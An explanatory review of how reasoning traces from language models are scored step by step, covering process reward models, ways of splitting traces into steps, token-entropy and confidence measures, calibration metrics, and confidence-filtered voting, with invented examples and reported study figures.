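# Step-Level Confidence and Process Reward Scores for Judging Reasoning Traces

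## What is a reasoning step, and what can a score on it mean?

A large language model that answers a hard question usually writes out its reasoning first. The full text, including the final answer, is a *trace*. A *step* is a segment of the trace that readers and programs treat as one unit of reasoning, often a line or a paragraph. A mistake in one step can make everything after it wrong. A *step score* is a number that indicates how reliable a step is. *Trace confidence* is one number for the whole trace, computed from the scores of its steps or of its tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. These scores help people find the faulty step in a solution, choose among several attempts at a problem, or reward good reasoning during training.

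Two kinds of trained scorer are common in this field. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives one score to a complete solution and learns from whether final answers are right. A *process reward model* (PRM) gives a score to each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form of this score as r = σ(f(x, s₁…sₜ)), where x is the problem, s₁…sₜ are the steps so far, f is the model's raw output and σ maps that output to the range from 0 to 1. In this form, a step's score depends only on the problem and the steps up to and including that one.

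Work on such scorers began with grade-school arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021) trained "verifiers" on solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was correct. They then sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022) compared this kind of training with training on human feedback about individual steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) made the comparison on harder problems. They collected 800,000 human labels on single steps and found that the scorer trained on step labels picked out correct solutions more often than the one trained on final answers.

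### Cutting a trace into steps

In the early experiments, step boundaries were clear because the researchers chose a format that marked them. Uesato and colleagues used solutions with each step on its own line, and Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their model to write that way. Some tasks also have natural boundaries. In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025), a step is one calculator query (5.1 per arithmetic problem on average) or one question in a conversation (13.5 per conversation).

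Models that reason at length don't follow a fixed layout. They try an approach, drop it, check an earlier line and come back. Researchers usually split the text at every blank line, and *ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026) defines a step as a span of text that ends in one. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) reports no agreed definition of a step and lists other ways to divide the text, including by single tokens or sentences, by special markers that the model emits as it writes, and by a separate prompt asking a model to divide it. Sentences tend to be too small for mathematics, where one inference often runs over several. Some confidence measures don't depend on the layout and instead average over a sliding window of a fixed number of tokens.

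There is little evidence that blank lines mark the boundaries between reasoning steps. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that explicit validation of any segmentation is limited. It relies on the human-labelled data of Lightman and colleagues, where line breaks often coincide with the start of a new subgoal. But those solutions came from a model trained to put one step on each line, so the same may not be true of free-form traces.

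Splitting a trace at blank lines can produce steps that are hard to score. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a small model placing blank lines before and after an equation, which separates the explanation from the equation that follows. A step that only announces an equation is neither right nor wrong, so a scorer has little to judge. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) adds that blank lines can fall inside program code, a long derivation or a list of cases, so it splits only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. Long traces also produce many steps. For one 14-billion-parameter model, Belkhiter and colleagues counted about 14 steps per problem on grade-school arithmetic and 469 on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, at roughly 28 tokens a step.

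One remedy is to have a language model divide the trace into steps. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) uses a model to insert boundary markers without altering the text. Xiong and colleagues instead taught the reasoning model to mark its own steps, each of which should serve a single purpose. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way produced an average of 6.8 steps per solution, compared with 9.9 when solutions were split at blank lines, with no change in accuracy.

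Another remedy is to split the trace where the model was uncertain. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) cuts where the model gave a low probability to the token it produced. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tried cutting at tokens with high *token entropy*, where the model's probabilities were spread over many possible next tokens, but the pieces were so short that the method needed a minimum length. Cutting this way also makes the step boundaries depend on the model's uncertainty, which matters if the score on each step measures uncertainty too.

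None of these methods is clearly right, and the choice affects the results. A wrong line that is its own step under one method may be grouped with three correct lines under another. Per-step error rates from two studies are comparable only if both studies split their traces into steps the same way.

### An invented example

Suppose that twelve pencils cost 3 pounds each, with 25% off, and the question is the total price. The right answer is 27 pounds. A model writes:

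- Step 1: 12 × 3 = 36.
- Step 2: 25% of 36 is 9.
- Step 3: 36 + 9 = 45.
- Step 4: The answer is 45.

Step 3 is wrong, although its arithmetic is faultless: the model added the discount when it should have subtracted it. Call this the failed trace. In a variant, the repaired trace, the first three steps are the same but the model then catches the mistake:

- Step 4: A discount lowers the price, so 36 − 9 = 27.
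- Step 5: The answer is 27.

### Four things a score can measure

A step score may represent the model's confidence in its wording, whether the step is valid, how likely the trace is to reach a correct answer from that point, or how reliable the scorer's estimate is. The table gives invented values for the first three.

| Step | Average token probability | Valid? | Chance of reaching 27 from here |
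|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 3 = 36 | 0.97 | yes | 0.95 |
| 2. 25% of 36 is 9 | 0.96 | yes | 0.95 |
| 3. 36 + 9 = 45 | 0.94 | no | 0.40 |
| 4, failed trace. The answer is 45 | 0.99 | no, by most rules | 0 |
| 4, repaired trace. 36 − 9 = 27 | 0.71 | yes | 0.98 |
| 5, repaired trace. The answer is 27 | 0.99 | yes | 1 |

**Confidence in wording.** A model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and these probabilities can be turned into a score with little extra computation. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025) computes a confidence value for each token and, for general reasoning tasks, averages the values over the step. This score measures how likely the model finds the wording. The wrong step scores 0.94 because almost any continuation of "36 + 9 =" other than 45 is unlikely. The repair step scores lowest because it departs from the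 preceding text, even though it is the step that corrects the answer.

**Step correctness** is whether a step is valid given the problem and the steps before it. Even human judges need rules to decide this. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Lightman and colleagues allowed a neutral label for steps that are technically valid but misleading or unhelpful.

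Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that the meaning of a step's score becomes less clear after the first error. The step "The answer is 45" follows from Step 3 but is still false. Uesato and colleagues marked every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues gave their scorer no labels past that point. Neither convention handles a repaired trace, in which a sound step follows a bad one. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed two rules in *Beyond the First Error*. "Error propagation" marks a step as incorrect if it builds on a mistake, and "error cessation" marks a step as correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, valid approach.

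Yang and colleagues also tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was sound, and in the other the model had made errors and then corrected them. One PRM classified 98% of the error-free solutions as correct and 88% of the corrected ones, while another fell from 79% to 27%. Part of that drop may come from different definitions of correctness, since a PRM that gives a solution a low score for an error that was later corrected has still found a real error.

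**Prefix success probability.** This is the chance that a given model, continuing from the steps so far, reaches the right final answer:

q = P(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

Nobody can observe q directly, so researchers estimate it with *rollouts*, which are sampled continuations from the partial trace to a final answer. If 6 of 16 rollouts from the end of Step 3 arrive at 27, the estimate is 6/16, or about 0.38. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sharply distinguish predicting the final outcome in this way from judging whether the current step is correct.

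Rollout success doesn't always match step correctness, because a model may recover from a bad step or find the rest of the problem too hard after a good one. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared rollout labels with human labels on the same steps. Across seven models that supplied the rollouts, the labels agreed 61% to 67% of the time, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Their lenient labelling rule passed a step if any single rollout succeeded, so these figures are weaker evidence about finer estimates of q. Rollout labels also depend on which model continues the trace. When Yang and colleagues had two different models complete the same solutions, the resulting labels matched on only 79% of steps.

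A high q also doesn't mean that the latest step helped. Xiong and colleagues compare a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% with one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. The second step has the higher q, even though it made success less likely.

**Reliability of the estimate.** Three successes in four rollouts and twelve in sixteen both give 0.75, but the estimate from the larger sample is more reliable. An ordinary PRM outputs a single number, which doesn't show this difference. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a PRM that predicts two numbers, a mean μ, the estimated success probability, and a concentration κ, which is higher when the predicted distribution is narrower around that mean. The distribution's standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), so when μ is 0.75, it is about 0.19 for a κ of 4 and about 0.04 for a κ of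 100.

Other methods also give information about a scorer's uncertainty. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes a PRM that assigns probabilities to several possible reward values, and *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) measures how much several scorers disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) starts from the probabilities that a judging model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether a step contains an error. A single probability near one half can mean either that the trace has an even chance of success or that the scorer has no information about it. A distribution concentrated on a narrow range of reward values can still be wrong.

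A scorer's name does not determine which of these quantities it outputs, so its training labels are a better guide to what its scores mean. Gadetsky and colleagues note that the literature uses "PRM" both for models of step correctness and for models of eventual success. Even an ORM can produce step scores. The one Uesato and colleagues trained predicts after every step whether the final answer will be right.

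### Choosing among traces

Many studies judge scores by how well they select an answer. *Majority voting*, also called self-consistency, samples many traces and takes the most frequent final answer; it needs no scorer. *Best-of-N* samples N traces and keeps the one with the highest score. If five attempts at the pencil problem end in 27, 45, 27, 27 and 45, majority voting returns 27. Best-of-5 returns the wrong answer, 45, if one of the failed traces has the highest score.

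### Ranking and calibration

Selection requires only that better items get higher scores. Reading a score as a probability requires more, and different measures test the two properties.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Three correct and three incorrect steps form nine pairs of one correct and one incorrect step, so a scorer that misorders one pair has an AUROC of 8/9, or about 0.89.

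*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 80% of the steps scored 0.8 should be correct. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is computed by grouping steps with similar scores, finding the gap between each group's average score and the share of its steps that are correct, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). Lower values are better for both measures.

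Three invented scorers, each marking the same six steps, show how the measures diverge. The ECE column uses groups one tenth wide.

| Scorer | Scores on valid steps | Scores on wrong steps | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

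Scorer A ranks the steps perfectly but is badly calibrated, with an average score of 0.96 when half of the steps are wrong. It would work well for picking the best of several candidates, but a user who accepts every step above 0.9 would accept all three errors. Scorer B is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one step from another. It still has a better Brier score than A because the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

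The mix of right and wrong steps also matters. In one set of training labels that Xiong and colleagues produced, 70.2% of steps counted as correct. On those labels, a scorer that gives every step 0.702 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.21, even though it doesn't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

All three measures also compare the score with a verdict, and which verdict to use depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Suppose a scorer gives 0.40 to Step 3 of the pencil problem and to many other invalid steps, and the model still reaches the correct answer from these steps 40% of the time. The score is then perfectly calibrated as an estimate of prefix success probability, but 0.40 too high every time as a probability that the step is valid.

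## Do token probabilities show which steps are wrong?

Step scores built from token probabilities take little compute, but they require access to those probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. Anyone who runs an open model can read the probabilities directly. In tests on labelled steps, these scores usually separate right steps from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, and sometimes worse than guessing. They are more informative about where in a trace errors tend to begin.

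### Measures for a single token

Let p₁, …, p_V be the probabilities a model gives to the V tokens in its vocabulary for its next token, ordered from most to least likely. Three measures are common, and all use natural logarithms.

The *sampled-token log-probability* concerns only the token that the model goes on to write:

L = log p(token written | problem, text so far)

A token's log-probability is 0 when the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it is more negative the less likely the token was. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) uses log-probability to check reasoning steps, on the premise that reliable text tends to have a high log-probability.

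*Token entropy* covers the whole vocabulary:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_V log p_V)

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy belongs to the position in the text, not to the word that fills it, so the entropy can differ each time the same word appears.

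*Token confidence* covers only the k likeliest tokens:

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k) / k

With k = 2, C is about 2.31 if the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, and about 0.80 if they have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. C is higher when the model is more confident, even though a likely token has a log-probability close to zero, because a dominant first token leaves very little probability for the second. The second token's log-probability is then a large negative number, which the minus sign in the formula turns into a high score.

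These measures can disagree, as three invented distributions show.

| Probabilities for the next token | Log-probability of the likeliest token | Entropy | Token confidence (k = 2) | p₁ − p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.31 | 0.97 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | −0.69 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.70, then 300 tokens at 0.001 each | −0.36 | 2.32 | 3.63 | 0.70 |

In the last row, one token is clearly the most likely, followed by a long tail of very unlikely alternatives. Entropy ranks this position as the least certain of the three, while token confidence ranks it as the most certain. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) criticizes entropy for this reason and proposes the gap between the top two probabilities, p₁ − p₂, as a better sign of a close decision. Token confidence can also mislead, because it rises when most of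 the probability lies outside the k most likely tokens. Two leading tokens with a probability of 0.1 each give a token confidence of 2.30, almost the same as the near-certain case in the first row. A larger k makes this problem less likely.

### From tokens to a step

The obvious way to give a step a single score is to average over its tokens, but the model is almost certain about most tokens in a trace. Wang and colleagues collected more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, as it worked on AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to total entropy. A step's average therefore depends mostly on a few uncertain tokens, and a long stretch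 of predictable text can dilute their effect.

A step of 20 tokens, with one token at an entropy of 2 and the rest at 0.01, has an average entropy of 0.11, the same as a step in which every token is at 0.11. The maximum distinguishes the two steps, since it is 2 in the first and 0.11 in the second. The 90th percentile is only 0.01 in the first step, because one high-entropy token doesn't affect it and it rises only when a larger share of the tokens is uncertain.

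Each way of pooling token probabilities makes a different assumption about how errors appear. Averaging assumes that doubt is spread across the step. *From Tokens to Steps* takes the lowest log-probability in the step, which assumes that one unlikely token makes the whole step suspect. *GUT* (2026) averages over short windows of tokens within the step because a full average can hide local uncertainty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedEvo*, a method for repairing medical reasoning, give equal weight to the mean and the 90th percentile of entropy. They also measure how far a step's score rises above the average of up to three preceding steps, which assumes that a sudden change matters as well as a high level.

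Other methods sort tokens by what they represent. For math problems, *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* averages only over tokens in mathematical expressions, on the grounds that symbols matter more to correctness than the words around them. This average would miss low confidence in a sentence that misreads the problem. For questions about tables, *Rethinking Stepwise Model Routing* (2026) keeps separate averages for tokens that come from the table and for ordinary text.

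The pencil problem shows why changing how token probabilities are pooled isn't enough to identify the wrong step. The wrong step, "36 + 9 = 45", had an average token probability of 0.94. Suppose its five tokens had probabilities of 0.99, 0.73, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. The minimum falls on the plus sign, which is where the model went wrong. But the later step that corrected the mistake had an average of 0.71, so its minimum can't be higher than that. Averaging and taking the minimum therefore both rank the correction below the error.

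There is little evidence on which rule works best. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *REWIND* that mean entropy identified wrong answers better than peak entropy when measured over whole responses, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.68. A long response is likely to contain a high peak even if it is correct, but this may be less of a problem within a short step.

### Testing the scores on labelled steps

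*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. It used three open models and three datasets: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems) and MoreHopQA (questions that require combining several facts). The models sampled 20 traces per question at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. Results are averages over 10,000 traces per dataset.

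The models filled in a template in which each step had a description, an intermediate result and a list of the earlier steps it relied on. GPT-4o then marked each step as correct or incorrect after seeing the problem, the right final answer and all the steps. Liu and colleagues compared these labels with several "white-box" scores, which need access to the model's probabilities. One was the step's average token entropy with its sign reversed, so that a higher score means more confidence. Another was length-normalised likelihood, the average log-probability of the tokens in the step. The table shows the AUROC of each score.

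| Dataset | Score | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Entropy | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | Likelihood | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| MATH | Entropy | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MATH | Likelihood | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| MoreHopQA | Entropy | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| MoreHopQA | Likelihood | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Entropy was close to useless on both mathematics datasets and modestly informative on MoreHopQA. Using a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, didn't help on MoreHopQA, where entropy again reached 0.61. Likelihood was below 0.5 in eight of the nine settings, so wrong steps tended to get higher scores than right ones. Two other white-box scores were no better. LeCo, which combines average token scores with measures of how scores vary within and between steps, ranged from 0.28 to 0.44 across the nine settings. Asking the model whether the step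 was true and using the probability of "true" as the score gave 0.40 to 0.53.

The very low likelihood figures need some caution. When a model samples at a temperature of 1.0, the expected log-probability of the next token is minus the entropy, so likelihood and entropy should rank long steps in roughly the same way. Yet for the DeepSeek model on MoreHopQA, likelihood scored 0.25 and entropy 0.61. Short steps, the template or an implementation detail may explain the gap. The results are good evidence that these scores didn't work well in this setup, but weaker evidence that likely text is generally wrong more often.

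In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled steps as factually correct or erroneous and tested entropy, perplexity and maximum token probability. Perplexity is a rescaled average log-probability, so it ranks steps in the same order as length-normalised likelihood. For Qwen2.5-7B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.63 on medical exam questions and 0.47 on biology questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.54 and 0.59. In each of these four settings, all three measures were within about 0.02 of one another. These small differences fit the mathematics better than the large gaps Liu and colleagues reported, and they suggest that switching token measures does little to improve the score.

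A fixed cut-off can also catch very different shares of wrong steps in different subjects. At the study's thresholds, entropy flagged 63% of Qwen's wrong steps on the medical exam questions but only 5% on the biology questions.

The labels may also be unreliable, since a judge that sees the right answer may mark down a sound step that doesn't seem to lead to it. Liu and colleagues tested their own methods on Lightman and colleagues' human-labelled steps, but the solutions in that dataset came without token probabilities, so the white-box scores couldn't be tested the same way. Still, noisy labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The best of Liu and colleagues' own methods, which learns from steps shared by correct solutions, beat entropy in all nine settings when tested against the same GPT-4o labels.

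### Evidence that entropy does track errors

Studies that look at where an error begins find a clearer pattern. In *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined mathematics and science traces from Qwen3-8B. They used a strong language model to find the errors, then had a model rate how likely each earlier error was to have caused a later one. They called an error with no likely cause among the earlier errors a *root error*. In the failed pencil trace, adding the discount is a root error and "The answer is 45" is its consequence.

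At each position, Jiang and colleagues computed the mean and variance of entropy over the last 15 tokens, rather than over a whole step. The variance is high when certain and uncertain tokens alternate. They called either value high if it was above the 75th percentile. The table gives error rates within the first solution the model attempted in each trace.

| Last 15 tokens | Rate of all errors | Rate of root errors |
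|---|---|---|
| Low entropy, low variance | 0.082 | 0.014 |
| High entropy only | 0.245 | 0.063 |
| High variance only | 0.198 | 0.052 |
| High entropy, high variance | 0.312 | 0.187 |

Root errors were about 13 times as common when entropy and variance were both high as when both were low. The pattern also held in the alternative solutions the model tried later in its traces, and for windows of 10 to 20 tokens. Entropy alone predicted root errors with an AUROC of 0.64, not far above the best step-level figures. Adding variance raised it to 0.72, and adding the product of the two raised it to 0.82. This suggests that averaging entropy over a step discards useful information about how it fluctuates.

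The 0.82 is limited evidence because it comes from a single model and because a language model labeled the errors. Four experts checked 500 pairs of errors, and the judging model agreed with them in 94% of cases on whether one error had caused the other, but that doesn't establish that the errors themselves were real. Even when entropy and variance were both high, fewer than one in five positions led to a root error, so flagging every such position would produce mostly false alarms.

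In *MedEvo*, Wang and colleagues grouped whole steps of medical image reasoning by entropy. The share of wrong steps rose from 16.2% in the lowest-entropy group to 64.1% in the highest. However, the model that locates errors in their system also receives an entropy-based suggestion about where to look. If that model's verdicts were used to label steps as wrong, the relationship is partly circular. Using entropy to guide the search raised the share of repairs that passed the system's checks from 19.8% to 25.2%, with one repair attempt per faulty trace.

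Work on visual questions supports the same conclusion. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) aligned traces at the first token of invented content and found sharp entropy spikes around it. This method shows that errors often come with spikes, but it can't show how many spikes occur without an error, which someone using spikes to find errors would need to know.

Ding and colleagues found that wrong responses from one mathematics model had, on average, about twice the mean entropy of correct responses to the same question. They therefore had a model rewrite its response from the sharpest rise in entropy just before the highest peak. Adding this targeted rewrite to a method that rewrites from random points raised accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems from 72.6% to 77.6%. They caution that the chosen point may not be the one that caused the failure.

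### Why the signal is weak

Only some causes of high entropy have to do with mistakes. A model may split its probability between "so" and "therefore", which makes no difference to the argument. It may split it between working out the discount on one pencil and on all twelve, where both routes are sound. Or it may split it between adding and subtracting the discount, which is the kind of uncertainty that someone checking the solution wants to find. All three can produce the same entropy. Zhao and colleagues criticize scores based on a model's output for mixing uncertainty about language with missing knowledge in this way.

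In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens *forking tokens* because they often determine which way the reasoning goes. Typical examples are "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". The tokens with the lowest entropy were often word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Because forking tokens account for most of the entropy, an average over a step may reflect how often the text changes direction more than whether its calculations are right. A wrong number inside an equation can easily fall among the low-entropy tokens.

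High entropy at a fork isn't a defect either. Wang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature separately for forking tokens and other tokens. Making the model more random at forks improved its AIME scores, and making it less random there hurt them. They also followed a model through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. By the end, about 87% of the positions in the top fifth for entropy were the same as before training. So a model can get much better at solving problems while its entropy stays high in mostly the same places, which would be surprising if entropy mainly marked likely mistakes.

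*TokUR* (2025) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which remains when several continuations are reasonable, from epistemic uncertainty, which reflects gaps in what the model has learned. In its worked examples, uncertainty rises at or near the token that gives a wrong final answer, but these examples were selected, so they can't show how often this happens.

A wrong step can also have low entropy. Liu and colleagues write that a model can be confident in a false step because the step follows a common misconception or a familiar pattern of language. They add that a model can give a valid step a low probability because its approach or wording is unusual.

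Errors also raise the probability that a model gives to later errors that follow from them. Once a trace contains "36 + 9 = 45", the model gives a high probability to "The answer is 45". To test whether such inherited errors explain the poor results, Liu and colleagues kept only the first wrong step of each MoreHopQA trace. The AUROC of entropy rose from 0.60 to 0.68 for Phi-4-reasoning but barely changed for the other two models, at 0.56 for Llama and 0.60 for DeepSeek. Inherited errors therefore explain at most part of the poor results.

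Ding and colleagues grouped questions by how often the model solved them in 20 attempts. They found that wrong responses had higher entropy on questions the model usually got right, and lower entropy on questions it usually got wrong. High entropy therefore tends to accompany occasional mistakes, but a mistake the model makes almost every time can look as certain as a correct answer.

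## Can token confidence across a whole trace separate right answers from wrong ones?

Scoring a whole trace is easier than scoring its steps because the score only needs to be higher for traces that end in the right answer, and doesn't need to locate an error. In tests on open models, token confidence carries information about correctness, but much of it is about which problems are hard for the model. Confidence is a weaker and less consistent guide to which of several attempts at the same problem are right.

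### Why an average can hide a breakdown

The simplest trace confidence is the average of token confidence over all N tokens:

C_avg = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) / N

Here C_i is the token confidence at position i, which is higher when one token has most of the probability. In 2025, Kang, Zhao and Song introduced a similar measure called *self-certainty*, a name later papers use for both. Their version measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform. For a single token, it equals C taken over all V tokens in the vocabulary, minus log V. Subtracting a constant doesn't change any ranking, so the two versions differ only in how many vocabulary tokens they include.

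Averaging over a long trace can hide a short breakdown. Suppose trace A has 20,000 tokens, with a confidence of 9 for 2,000 tokens in the middle and 15 for the rest. Its average is 14.4, the same as that of trace B, which has a confidence of 14.4 at every token.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, proposed several measures that can distinguish such traces. Their method, DeepConf, starts from a sliding window that averages the last n tokens at each position i:

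W_i = (C_{i−n+1} + … + C_i) / n

*Lowest group confidence* is the smallest W_i in the trace. *Bottom 10% group confidence* is the average of the lowest tenth of the W_i values. *Tail confidence* is the average over a fixed number of tokens at the end, so with the same n it equals the last window, W_N. With windows of 2,000 tokens, the two invented traces get these scores:

| Measure | Trace A | Trace B |
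|---|---|---|
| Average | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Lowest group | 9.0 | 14.4 |
| Bottom 10% | 10.35 | 14.4 |
| Tail | 15.0 | 14.4 |

Tail confidence ranks A above B because the breakdown is in the middle. Fu and colleagues include this measure because the last steps determine the answer and because they observed that long reasoning often gets worse towards the end.

The main DeepConf experiments use windows of 2,048 tokens. Shorter traces need shorter windows, and *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) uses 64-token windows when applying DeepConf to a model with half a billion parameters.

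### Voting with the most confident traces

Fu and colleagues tested these scores by voting. They sampled 4,096 complete traces for each problem, drew 512 of them at random, and repeated the draw 64 times. In each draw they kept either the most confident 10% of traces (about 51) or the most confident 90%. Each remaining trace then had a vote weighted by its confidence:

V(a) = the sum of the confidence scores of all kept traces that end in answer a

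The models were DeepSeek-8B (a version of Qwen3-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1), Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. All five date from 2025, so the results may not carry over to newer models. Each model solved problems from four mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT 2025. The DeepSeek and Qwen models also answered GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which makes 23 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows percent accuracy for some of these combinations and the average across all 23.

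| Model and benchmark | Majority voting | Average, 10% kept | Lowest group, 10% kept | Tail, 10% kept | Tail, 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 69.6 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME24 | 85.3 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 86.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME25 | 97.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME25 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 75.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
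| All 23 combinations | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 83.3 |

With tail confidence and 10% of traces kept, accuracy rose in 16 of the 23 combinations, fell in six and stayed the same in one. Filtering produced nearly all of the change. When Fu and colleagues kept every trace and only weighted the votes, average accuracy was 83.0% with plain average confidence and 83.2% with tail confidence, compared with 83.0% for majority voting.

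The results only weakly support the idea that local measures are better than a plain average. The plain average did slightly better than tail confidence in the most striking success, DeepSeek-8B on HMMT25. Across all combinations, tail confidence was ahead by about half a point, but almost three quarters of that lead came from GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT25, where the plain average did very badly. Position in the trace mattered more clearly, as filtering by confidence in the first 10% of each trace lowered average accuracy to 81.9%.

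HMMT25 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The gain from 69.6% to 83.9% is about four problems, and the loss from 92.9% to 88.9% is about one. Repeating the draw 64 times averages out the luck of which traces end up in the vote, but every repetition uses the same 30 problems.

### How keeping few traces concentrates an error

Suppose 400 of 512 traces for the pencil problem end in 27 and 112 end in 45. Majority voting returns 27. But if 30 of the 51 most confident traces end in 45, keeping only the most confident 10% returns 45, even though only 22% of all traces end in that answer. Keeping the most confident 90% removes only 51 traces, too few to overturn a lead of 288.

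With equal weights, an answer that appears in 26 of the 512 traces can win a vote among the top 51. Filtering can therefore recover a correct answer that most traces miss, but it can also replace a correct majority answer with a confident error. As the previous section described, a mistake that a model makes almost every time can look as certain as a correct answer.

Fu and colleagues filtered traces by lowest group confidence in 20 combinations of model and mathematics competition. Keeping the most confident 10% of traces raised accuracy in 12 combinations, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in the other eight, by up to 4.7 points. They attribute the losses to cases where confidence concentrates on a wrong answer. Keeping 90% was safer but made little difference, changing accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.7 points. They also use the same measure to stop low-confidence traces early, which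 saves computation.

A later test found a larger drop in accuracy from filtering. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, sampled 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Keeping only the 10% with the highest tail confidence left about 13 votes per question. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.3% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 93.7% on MATH, and from 81.7% to 74.7% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They suggest that filtering may have worked less well than it did for Fu and colleagues because they sampled fewer traces.

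### Better attempts or easier problems?

A confidence score can have a high AUROC without helping anyone choose between attempts at the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. The score is 1 for every response to the first question, nine of which are right, and 0 for every response to the second, one of which is right. The AUROC is 0.9 across all 20 responses but 0.5 within each question.

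Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect trace, and λ is the share of pairs in which both traces answer the same problem. In the example from Zhou and colleagues, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so λ is 0.18. If a study samples only one trace per problem, λ is zero and the result can't show whether confidence helps choose between attempts at the same problem.

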